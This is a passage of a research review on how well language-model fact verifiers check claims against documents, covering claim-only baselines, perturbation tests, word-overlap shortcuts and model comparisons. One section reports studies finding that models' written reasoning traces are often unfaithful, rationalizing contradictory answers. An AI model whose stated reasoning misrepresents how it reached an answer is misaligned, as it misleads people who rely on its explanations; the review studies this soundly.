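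Finally, the paper mentions a "strong correlation" between benchmark performance and the prevalence of direct extraction, but gives no coefficient and doesn't say whose performance it refers to. The correlation would be important evidence if it held up, but with only nine datasets, it would have to be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The datasets also differ in document length, subject and labelling rules, any of which could produce a correlation.

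### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its verdict

Even if the traces were coded perfectly, the study would show only how GPT-4o-mini explained its verdicts. A trace is called *faithful* if the written reasoning is what produced the answer, and there is considerable evidence that traces often aren't faithful.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered "no" to both, which is contradictory. Its arguments look plausible separately but conflict with each other: in one trace it compared the hemispheres, and in the other it argued that the comparison was meaningless because the places were so far apart.

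They tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the verification traces, had the highest rate, at 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 0.04%, with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens. Raising that limit to 64,000 increased its rate slightly.

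These questions test what a model remembers. A grounding benchmark supplies the text, so a model may have less opportunity to invent convenient facts. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, so some of the inconsistency may not be rationalization. Still, GPT-4o-mini is a poor choice for a study that relies on a model's explanations to show how it reached its answers.

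A model can also write down a wrong step in its trace and still reach the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of research on unfaithful reasoning, calls these "silent errors". The small verifier made a similar mistake in the boiling-point example, where its trace equated 100C with 100F before accepting the claim.

Other traces may be incomplete. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may fail to mention an influential cue because it had limited room to write. The prompt here asked for a short description, so a model might have combined three passages and quoted only the most important one.

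A reasoning trace seems to influence the answer more when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step hadn't determined it. For Gemma-2-9B, the change led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The model's original accuracy on these three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

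The types of alteration differed between the sets, so Jia and Mu also compared the effect of numerical changes, which caused about 16 times as many errors on hard arithmetic problems as on GSM8K. If verification works the same way, the traces for easy items may have had little effect on the verdicts. A short trace that quotes one sentence would then be weak evidence about how the model solved the item, though the item could still be easy.

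Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, looked at whether a reader can tell which steps in a trace matter. They defined the importance of a step as its *advantage*:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Here V(*s*) is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer given the text so far, *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the same probability once the model has added step *a*. The estimates come from restarting the model 50 times from each point in the trace. In one geometry problem, two steps about checking for an error looked almost identical, but one had no effect and the other raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

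In Du and colleagues' experiments, language models identified the important steps from the text better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best achievable result. Training helped much more for responses that ended in a wrong answer than for those that ended in a right one. The verification study kept only traces with right answers, the kind whose text Du and colleagues found least informative. However, their experiments used mathematics problems, and the traces were often much longer than a short explanation of a verdict.

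*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear relationship between how faithful a trace was and whether its answer was correct, so keeping only the traces with correct verdicts doesn't solve the faithfulness problem either.

None of this shows which way the coding is biased. A model that silently combined passages but quoted only one would make synthesis look rarer than it is. A model that recognized a fact and then searched for a quotation to justify its verdict would make direct extraction look too common. But a model that listed several passages when one was enough would make synthesis look too common.

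The traces make it plausible that most LLM-AggreFact items can be settled with a simple explanation that refers to the text. A small model labelled about four-fifths of the items correctly, and most of its explanations were of this kind. The study doesn't support a reliable estimate of the share of items that need more than this, such as synthesis or calculation.

### Rating the items directly

No one seems to have published a replication of the study with another model writing the traces. The companion paper reaches similar conclusions, but it uses the same traces, so it isn't independent confirmation. A more basic difficulty for any replication is that people can reach the same verdict on the same item in different ways.

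*LiTEx* shows that people often agree on a label for different reasons. Each of its 1,002 items had three explanations written by people who chose the same label, and for 61.2% of the items, the explanations fell into more than one category. In one item, about a person in a sweatshirt and a tank top, one annotator reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and another that nobody would wear a tank top in Alaska. The share rose to 78% for items where the text entailed the statement. This matters for the verification study because most of its items are of that kind. The class weights that Rao and colleagues used in one training experiment imply that about 79% of the kept claims are supported, assuming the weights follow the usual formula.

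The reasoning in an explanation therefore depends partly on who is explaining. A benchmark designer needs to know the item's *reasoning demand*, which is the inference that anyone who solves it must make. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly describes demands as the requirements that "a fully competent solver must satisfy" to answer correctly.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed ADeLe, a method for rating the demands a question makes. Its 18 scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and each level has written criteria and example questions. One scale covers locating specific elements in a body of information, which is close to evidence finding. Others cover logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and several kinds of knowledge.

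A separate scale, volume, measures how long a competent person would need to complete the task. Ten simple additions take longer than one and offer more chances for error, but the quantitative reasoning is no harder. The same distinction would help with AggreFact-CNN, where a 56-word claim with six easily checked parts would get a higher rating than a short claim for volume, but not necessarily for reasoning.

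Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They found that many benchmarks lacked a good range of difficulty in the ability they were supposed to measure, or made substantial demands on other abilities. Five people also rated a sample of questions, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o's ratings closely matched the consensus these raters reached after discussion, with an average correlation of 0.86.

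Applying these scales to LLM-AggreFact would avoid several problems with traces. Raters could include the 6,300 items that GPT-4o-mini got "wrong", and the ratings wouldn't depend on how any particular model explained its verdict. But a rating is still a judgement, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for it. None of the 18 scales specifically covers combining separate passages, so somebody would have to write one that does.

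*Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* uses a method designed for claim verification that breaks each pair of claim and evidence into the basic types of reasoning needed to connect them. It mainly distinguishes deductive reasoning, where the conclusion follows from the evidence, from abductive reasoning, where the reader infers the most plausible explanation. This would separate a unit conversion from a guess about what a speaker meant, although both might appear in a trace as "implication".

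Another option is to test which evidence an item needs. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very long documents, gives each question a reasoning type and marks the evidence for its answer. Automatic checks test how sensitive a question is to leaving out one branch of the document. People then verify that the answer follows from the marked evidence and that questions about several documents need more than one of them. If a claim is still supported after one of two quoted passages is removed, the item didn't require combining them, even if the trace mentions both.

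## What happens when the claim or the document is altered

A more direct way to find out what a verifier relies on is to change its input and see whether its verdict changes. This method doesn't depend on a model's explanation of itself. Researchers have hidden the document, deleted telltale sentences from it, changed single facts, reworded claims, and supplied documents that contradict what a model learned in training.

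### Hiding the document

The simplest experiment is the *claim-only baseline*, in which the verifier gets the claim but no document. If it does better than guessing, something other than the document helps predict the labels.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on the claims in FEVER without any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. NSMN, the best system in FEVER's competition, used the evidence and scored only about 8 points higher than BERT.

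The main reason was how annotators had written false claims. They often negated a true sentence, so 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were refuted, as were 88% of those containing "failed to". General knowledge seems to have mattered less, since another claim-only classifier scored 57.3% when it started with word meanings learned from a large collection of text and 54.1% with random ones.

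This shows that FEVER's claims contain clues to their labels, but a verifier may still use the document when it has one. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) trained a similar model, RoBERTa, with and without the evidence. The model scored 61.5% on FEVER with the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence, so the evidence made a large difference.

Newer models can also succeed without the document because they remember many facts. In *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models*, Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 FEVER claims that were either supported or refuted. Without evidence, BERT had an F1 score of 0.62 and GPT-4o mini 0.80. GPT-4o mini had no special training on FEVER, so it probably recognized the facts rather than the annotators' phrasing. A full system with access to a database and web search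 reached about 0.93.

### Claim-only results from 2026

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four datasets. The most surprising results came from ClimateCheck, which matches claims from social media with scientific abstracts.

| Method | Trained on ClimateCheck | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | no | none | 34.9% |
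| Simple classifier using word frequencies | yes | claim | 60.2% |
| Longformer, a small language model | yes | claim | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | claim | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | claim and retrieved abstracts | 34.5% |
| SANCTUARY, a leading fact-checking system | no | claim and retrieved abstracts | 37.0% |

On ClimateCheck, a classifier that counts words in the claim beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that also had the evidence. The comparison is uneven because the classifier was trained on ClimateCheck's labels, while Llama had seen none of them.

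The classifier may also have been trained on some of the test claims. ClimateCheck's original release had 435 distinct claims in 3,048 claim-abstract pairs. Usmanova and colleagues list 3,199 claims, which suggests they counted pairs. If pairs with the same claim were in both the training and test data, the classifier could have learned that claim's usual label. But Usmanova and colleagues report removing duplicate claims, so it isn't clear how much this matters.

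The evidence was also poor, because the search method that supplied Llama's abstracts found only 6.5% of the relevant ones in its top five results. A verifier that answers "not enough information" when given irrelevant abstracts is judging the text correctly, but it is marked wrong if the dataset's label is "supports". Llama may therefore have scored low with evidence partly because it used the documents rather than ignoring them. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from fact-checking websites, retrieved evidence raised the same model's accuracy by 6.8 points.

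*ClimateSense at ClimateCheck 2026* also suggests that the search was much of the problem. Its system used stronger retrieval and gave the results to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model not trained on the task. The system had the best verification score in that year's ClimateCheck competition, although that score depends on finding abstracts as well as on verdicts.

Usmanova and colleagues separated the two problems by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with no evidence, with retrieved evidence, and with the evidence that human annotators had chosen.

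| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved by a search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

They conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck. The first and last rows matter more for measuring verification. Claude judged only four more AVeriTeC claims and one more ClimateCheck claim correctly when given the right evidence, and the samples are too small for these differences to be reliable. Claude could answer most of these items without reading any evidence, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can check a claim against a text.

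*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a similar pattern on AVeriTeC, where the claim-only setting was the most useful of those it compared. A likely cause is that models remember the fact-checks from training. *DEFAME* (2024) notes that AVeriTeC's claims date from 2021 or earlier, while GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023 and probably includes many of the published fact-checks. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than GPT-4o, so its training data may include them too.

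These results don't carry over directly to grounding benchmarks. Remembered facts help on fact-checking datasets, where the label usually follows the truth of the claim, but they should help less on LLM-AggreFact, where the label depends only on the document. Models wrote most of LLM-AggreFact's claims, so the claims are also unlikely to reflect the habits of FEVER's annotators. However, none of the claim-only studies described here tested LLM-AggreFact, and its claims could contain other cues to the label.

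One possible cue to a claim's label is the dataset the claim comes from. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) combines two scientific datasets into a benchmark with three labels. All 152 contradicted claims come from one dataset, and all 1,025 claims with too little evidence come from the other. A classifier that recognized the dataset could rule out one of the three labels from that alone.

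In LLM-AggreFact, recognizing the dataset wouldn't raise the official score by itself, because that score uses balanced accuracy within each dataset.

### Deleting the verdict from the evidence

Evidence can also leak the answer, because articles from fact-checking sites often state their verdict and a model can copy it without examining the facts. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) compared BERT models given only the claim with models given only the evidence. The claim-only models did better when the evidence contained no leaked verdict.

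Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, tested the effect on language models. Their dataset, Politi-Fact-Only, has 2,982 political claims with articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each claim has one of five labels, ranging from "true" to "false". Annotators read each article and deleted statements of the verdict, commentary that hinted at it, and analysis written after the claim appeared. This removed about 18% of the text.

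One claim was that a photo showed a crash in Eminence, Indiana. The article called the picture "mischaracterized" and said "this photo doesn't show it". Once such remarks are removed, a model has to rely on facts, such as the fact that the photographer took the picture in Fort Worth, Texas.

Llama 3.1 70B had a macro F1 of 0.572 on the full articles and 0.316 on the filtered ones. HiSS, a method that breaks claims into smaller ones, fell from 0.605 to 0.226 with the same model. Shukla and colleagues' system, which asks and answers a series of questions about the claim, fell only from 0.450 to 0.416. It scored lower than Llama alone on the full articles, perhaps because its narrow questions kept it from taking the verdict directly from the text.

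The deletions might have removed facts that the verdict depends on, as well as commentary, but two results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the fall in scores. Three annotators and a PolitiFact fact-checker labelled 200 items with an agreement of 0.71, and the question-asking system scored only slightly lower after the filtering. The fall is also too large to be noise. When the question-asking system had no evidence, its scores on the two versions of the dataset differed by 0.04 even though the claims were essentially the same, which gives a rough measure of the noise.

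This result fits the narrow-entailment reading. Llama's verdicts depended on the article's content, but it did much better when a sentence stated the answer. The result doesn't show how well Llama combines evidence, because many filtered articles probably still contain one decisive passage, as the photo example does.

### Changing one fact

An experimenter can test what a verifier does when it has both the claim and the document by keeping the claim the same and changing the evidence so that the correct label flips. Claim-only baselines can't show this because they omit the document.

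Schuster and colleagues did this with 239 FEVER items. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and second evidence about a contrary fact, then combined them in all four ways:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: he is an English actor** | supported | refuted |
| **Claim: he is an American actor** | refuted | supported |

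Every claim appears once with each label, so a verifier that used only the claims would score exactly 50% on the full set of 956 pairs. Three systems trained on FEVER did badly on the newly written pairs. NSMN scored 58.7%, down from 81.8% on ordinary FEVER items, and BERT scored 58.3%, down from 86.2%.

NSMN must have used the evidence to some extent, even though these scores look close to guessing. Schuster and colleagues started only from items that NSMN labelled correctly. If it had ignored the evidence, it would have given the original claim the same label when the evidence changed, which would be wrong. It would have got one of the two pairs with the new claim right, scoring one in three, or 33%.

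The new evidence also often contradicts facts, such as Tim Roth being English. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so some of the drop may come from a conflict with what it learned there rather than from its reliance on phrasing.

Training methods designed to reduce this reliance helped only moderately. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) compares such methods, and the best reached about 66% on the symmetric set.

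Real changes to Wikipedia are a less artificial source of such pairs. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was correct until July 2019. A later dataset, VitaminC, uses this idea. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), it pairs a claim with two very similarly worded passages, one that supports the claim and one that contradicts it.

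When two passages use almost the same words but only one supports the claim, a verifier that relies on word matching should score close to 50%. A good score would therefore rule out simple word matching. It wouldn't distinguish narrow entailment from full verification, since a single passage is enough to decide each claim.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, made the equivalent change to the claim. They used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their source, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few edits as possible. A good verifier should give the corrected version a higher score.

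GPT-4o-mini, when prompted to rate each summary, consistently gave higher scores after errors were corrected. Scores from QuestEval, an older method, did not meaningfully improve. With some of the other methods, adding an irrelevant sentence copied from the source raised the score at least as much as correcting the error, even though the added sentence fixed nothing.

### Rewording the claim

Researchers can also make edits that should leave the verdict unchanged. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) applied 16 kinds of edits to the claims in a FEVER test set of about 10,000 items, without changing the evidence. They tested three language models with seven or eight billion parameters and a BERT model trained on FEVER. The results below show accuracy, and the language models were given no examples.

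| Edit to the claim | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 72.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
| "Did not" becomes "didn't" | 47.6% | 70.3% | 75.7% | 81.4% |
| Numerals become words | 47.2% | 70.2% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Synonyms replace adjectives | 46.8% | 69.7% | 74.3% | 81.4% |
| Words in random order | 35.7% | 60.3% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| Lookalike symbols replace half the characters | 37.5% | 46.6% | 50.9% | 48.7% |

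Mistral and Gemma lost about 3 points when synonyms replaced adjectives, less than one would expect if they only matched words. BERT and Llama lost more than 10, but some of that loss may not come from the change in wording. BERT fell by 12.6 points when contractions replaced full forms and by 12.2 when full forms replaced contractions. Many claims contain neither, so the similar losses suggest that the altered test sets differed from the original in some other way, such as formatting or the choice of claims.

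The loss from random word order makes more sense as a sign of robustness than as a lack of it, which is how Mamta and Cocarascu treat every loss. A verifier that only counted shared words would give the same verdict in any order, so the drop of about 12 points for Mistral and Gemma shows that they use more than word overlap. Scrambling can also destroy a claim's meaning, in which case the original label no longer applies.

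The results with lookalike symbols, as in "5candal", mostly concern spelling. They are of little use for determining whether a verifier can judge evidence once it has recognized the words.

*FACTEVAL* tests only edits that preserve meaning. Its number edits turn "23" into "twenty-three" but never into "24", and it doesn't add a "not" that reverses a claim. It can therefore show that a verifier is too sensitive to wording, but not whether the verifier misses wrong figures.

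Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 reword summaries without changing their meaning, including by adding negation. One summary said that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said that the author did not realize the test was not on the day they thought. Such changes often lowered the scores from UniEval and a small version of MiniCheck. GPT-4o-mini's scores were more stable, though not completely. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that GPT-4 may have changed the meaning of a few summaries.

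Adding phrases with no factual content to claims also raised the specialized verifiers' scores. Appending "The document discusses" to a claim that water has "structural memory" raised MiniCheck's score from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold for a "supported" verdict on LLM-AggreFact. Across the specialized verifiers, such phrases raised scores by about 0.10 to 0.15 on average, roughly as much as correcting a factual error, but they barely changed GPT-4o-mini's scores.

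The phrases contain no information about water or any other subject, so the specialized verifiers must be responding partly to surface features. GPT-4o-mini's results fit narrow entailment better, because its scores rose with factual corrections and otherwise stayed fairly steady.

### How much word overlap explains

Word overlap has long been competitive with more elaborate methods. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a simple count of shared words correlated at 0.14 with human judgements of factual accuracy, compared with 0.20 for FactCC, a model trained to assess factual accuracy.

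Ramprasad and Wallace measured how far shallow features go on newer data, including most of LLM-AggreFact. They trained a small classifier on features such as shared word pairs, shared names, similarity of sentences, and the length of the source relative to the summary. It never had to work out whether the source supported the summary. They then sorted test items by how well this classifier did:

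- **Easy:** it was right, and its confidence wasn't in the lowest fifth.
- **Medium:** it was right but had low confidence, or was wrong with low confidence.
- **Hard:** it was wrong, and its confidence wasn't in the lowest fifth.

All six verifiers did best on the easy items and worst on the hard ones. The older methods' scores already fell sharply on medium items, while MiniCheck's and GPT-4o-mini's fell less.

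Verifiers would show this pattern if they relied on the same shallow features, but label errors would also produce it. Suppose a claim copies the document almost word for word and an annotator wrongly marks it as unsupported. The shallow classifier will confidently accept the claim, so the item will count as hard, and a verifier that correctly accepts it will lose a point. The drop on hard items therefore somewhat overstates how much verifiers rely on shallow features.

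Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, looked for the same reliance in five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact's development set: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, including the 7B model. For each claim, they measured the share of adjacent word pairs that also occur in the document, then compared the verifiers' errors at different levels of overlap.

All five tended to reject supported claims that used different words from the document and to accept unsupported claims that used the same words. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared much of the document's wording.

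A verifier that relied entirely on overlap would catch almost none of those claims, so these verifiers were using more than overlap. High-overlap errors may also be harder to catch for other reasons, since a copied sentence with one wrong detail differs only slightly from a correct one. Godbole and Jia compared existing claims rather than rewriting them, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. Ramprasad and Wallace's edits separate them more directly and suggest that surface wording has some effect of its own, at least on small specialized verifiers.

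In the trace study, a one-billion-parameter verifier most often failed by accepting similar wording as support, which fits this pattern. Together, these results suggest that small verifiers do something between word matching and narrow entailment. The results are less informative about current frontier models, because the strongest model tested in either overlap study was GPT-4 Turbo.

### Splitting the document

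In an experiment that bears on synthesis, Godbole and Jia also made MiniCheck-7B check each claim against sections of about 500 tokens, one at a time, and accept it if any section supported it. Some small verifiers work this way because they can't read a long document at once, but MiniCheck-7B could read the full documents.

They then identified claims whose matching word pairs were spread over more than one section. On 8 of 11 datasets, splitting the document changed the verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" for more than 10% of these claims. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. When a single section contained all the matching word pairs, verdicts changed less often, and fewer than 10% became "unsupported" on 9 of the 11 datasets.

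MiniCheck-7B uses separate parts of the document for some LLM-AggreFact claims. This is one of the few results that suggests more than narrow entailment, but there are simpler explanations than synthesis. A claim with two independent parts will fail if the evidence for each is in a different section, even though checking the claim doesn't require inferring anything from the two together. A section may also refer to "the company" without naming it. The experiment doesn't show how many of the changed verdicts were originally correct, or how many involved the kind of inference in the 558-minute example.

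### Documents that contradict what a model knows

If a document agrees with a model's memory, a correct verdict doesn't show which one the model used. Ramprasad and Wallace separated them with ConflictBank, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia and false versions of them. Each false version comes with an altered article that supports it. They gave GPT-4o-mini four combinations to rate:

| | Real article | Altered article |
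|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | supported | unsupported |
| **False claim** | unsupported | supported |

A verifier that follows the document should score the true claim higher when given the real article and the false claim higher when given the altered one. GPT-4o-mini gave the unsupported claim the higher score in 0.2% of cases with real articles and about 3% with altered ones. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed by a statistically significant amount with altered articles.

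Memory therefore interfered, but GPT-4o-mini still followed the document about 97% of the time. Ramprasad and Wallace emphasize the increase, which matters to anyone checking claims against fiction, contested reports or recently updated facts. The 97% matters more for interpreting benchmark scores, because it makes it unlikely that most of GPT-4o-mini's success comes from ignoring the text.

The figure may overstate GPT-4o-mini's ability, because the model may not have known some of the Wikipedia facts and so had no conflict between memory and document to resolve. Word matching could also solve many of these items. If someone changes a birthplace from Paris to Rome throughout an article, the claim that mentions Rome will share more words with the article than the claim that mentions Paris. So although the test is good at distinguishing use of the document from use of memory, it is poor at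 showing whether a model judges entailment or only matches words.

Results on AVeriTeC offer some indirect evidence about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Poor search results cut its accuracy by more than half, but they should have done little harm if it had relied more on its memory than on the text. The documents evidently affected its answers, even when they were less useful than its memory.

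## Whether larger models and explicit reasoning raise scores

If many items in a benchmark require combining evidence or calculating, models that are better at those things should score higher. Researchers can test this by comparing small verifiers with large ones, or one model's scores with and without written reasoning. These comparisons are less direct than altering a document, but they cover whole benchmarks and more recent models.

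### A small verifier that matched GPT-4

In 2024, specialized verifiers scored well below GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact. Tang and colleagues thought this was because they overlooked parts of a claim and struggled to reason across sentences, so they built training data that required both. For half of it, they started from claims that people had written:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
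3. GPT-4 writes a document containing the information from all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version with one sentence left out, then checks that the fact has lost its support.

Suppose the claim is that a bridge is older than a tunnel, and a document gives the bridge's date as 1890 in one sentence and the tunnel's as 1925 in another. If the second date is removed, the document no longer supports the claim, even though most of its wording is the same.

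For the other half, the researchers started from real documents. GPT-4 summarized a section in one sentence. They then deleted the section's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary still had support. Three of the researchers checked 40 examples of each kind, and the labels matched their consensus for 80% of the first kind and 78% of the second.

The best verifier in the original paper had 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an older entailment dataset. Its average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the whole test cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. The last column below shows GPT-4's results when it checked each fact in a claim separately.

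| Dataset | MiniCheck, 770M | GPT-4 | GPT-4, claims split into facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 69.9 | 66.7 | 70.1 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 74.3 | 76.5 | 74.3 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 73.6 | 71.4 | 70.9 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 77.3 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| WiCE | 72.2 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| Reveal | 86.2 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| ClaimVerify | 74.6 | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 74.7 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| ExpertQA | 59.0 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
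| LFQA | 85.2 | 83.1 | 84.9 |
| Average | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.6 |

GPT-4 and the small verifier have similar averages but differ widely on individual datasets. GPT-4 led by 8.2 points on WiCE, and the small verifier led by 7.0 on ClaimVerify. In the trace study, about half of the AggreFact-CNN traces showed synthesis. If those items required synthesis, one would expect GPT-4 to lead on that dataset, but it trailed by 3.2 points. On ExpertQA, all 18 verifiers that Tang and colleagues tested scored between 52% and 60%, so that dataset can hardly distinguish good verifiers from bad ones.

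The small verifier may have scored about as well as GPT-4 because its new training data taught it to combine sentences, in which case the benchmark could still require that skill. Without that data, its score fell from 74.7% to 59.9%, but much of the drop came from using a fixed cut-off. The verifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 and accepts a claim if the number is above 0.5. When Tang and colleagues instead chose the best cut-off for each dataset, the version without the new data scored 69.1% and the full version 75.1%, a gap of 6 points instead of almost 15. Some of that gap may come from learning to combine sentences, but the new examples also resembled the benchmark's items more closely than the older entailment data did.

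### Splitting claims into facts

Most claims in the benchmark contain two to four facts. Checking each fact separately did not consistently raise scores, which suggests that verifiers do not often fail because they overlook one. It raised GPT-4's average by 0.3 points and lowered the small MiniCheck model's by 1.4. For four other specialized verifiers and two other versions of MiniCheck, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting claims also multiplies the cost by two to four, and Tang and colleagues advise against it unless it clearly improves accuracy.

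GPT-4's average score changed little, but its scores rose on some datasets and fell on others. It gained 5.6 points on ClaimVerify and 3.4 on AggreFact-CNN, where claims are unusually long, but lost 2.8 on WiCE and 2.2 on AggreFact-XSum. Splitting claims probably helps with some long ones and hurts elsewhere, for example when a fact no longer makes sense without the rest of its sentence.

This experiment says little about synthesis, since splitting doesn't help with claims like the 558-minute one.

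### Newer and larger models

Small verifiers remained competitive with the next generation of models. MiniCheck-7B ranks first on LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard page, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. Rao and colleagues report scores of 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.9% for GPT-4o. Bespoke Labs trained MiniCheck-7B on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B. Among general-purpose models, newer and larger ones usually do better, according to the leaderboard page.

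*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-5. It used six of the datasets, in versions that Seo and colleagues had filtered to remove doubtful labels, and reported macro F1, so its scores aren't comparable with the balanced accuracies above.

| Dataset | MiniCheck-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimVerify | 85.6 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 87.7 |
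| ExpertQA | 72.9 | 68.3 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 75.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 86.8 | 86.0 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 90.4 |
| Reveal | 91.0 | 86.9 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 93.7 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 74.3 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 82.9 | 80.2 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 77.8 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 87.6 |
| Average | 81.4 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.9 |

GPT-5 scores 4.5 points higher than MiniCheck-7B on average, a modest gap given how much more capable it is at most other tasks. The gap is widest on the two sets of dialogue summaries, at 5.9 and 9.8 points, perhaps because dialogue requires more inference. In the flight-delay example, the verifier has to notice that an expert concedes one point and disputes another. Document length doesn't explain the wider gap, because ClaimVerify has the longest documents of the six sets and the smallest gap.

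Explicit reasoning doesn't explain the ranking either. OpenAI built o3 to reason at length before answering, but it has the same average score as GPT-4.1, which doesn't do this. ClearCheck, a verifier from Seo and colleagues that reasons before answering, averaged 79.4, below MiniCheck-7B, which answers directly.

MiniCheck-7B did better than GPT-4o on the six ordinary datasets, but worse on a harder test that Bai and colleagues built. The test has 519 summaries, most of them between 100 and 200 words long, and about half contain an error that GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet inserted. Some errors reverse cause and effect, and others attribute two people's actions to one of them. When the models only had to decide whether a summary contained an error, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 90.0% and MiniCheck-7B 68.4%.

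This comparison is partly unfair to MiniCheck-7B, which was designed for single sentences. GPT-4o may also have an advantage in spotting errors that it helped to write. But FactCG, another specialized verifier, was trained on claims that require several steps of inference, and it scored 87.6% on the same summaries. That is 19 points above MiniCheck-7B on this harder test, although FactCG averaged 80.3 on the six ordinary datasets, about a point below MiniCheck-7B.

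Verifiers also differed widely in *DeepFact* (2026), which tests them on claims from long research reports. Its own verifier, built for this task, was 83.4% accurate, 24.9 points above the best traditional fact-checker. Checking these claims may require finding evidence as well as judging it, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

### Turning a model's reasoning on and off

Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with its thinking mode off and on. The tests use the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and HoVer, a set of claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other models are identical to those in *InFi-Check*, which has some of the same authors, so they are presumably also macro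 F1 scores on the filtered datasets.

| Dataset | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 65.5 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| ClaimVerify | 75.4 | 88.0 | 12.6 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 75.5 | 86.8 | 11.3 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 65.5 | 76.8 | 11.3 |
| WiCE | 72.7 | 81.8 | 9.1 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 82.9 | 91.4 | 8.5 |
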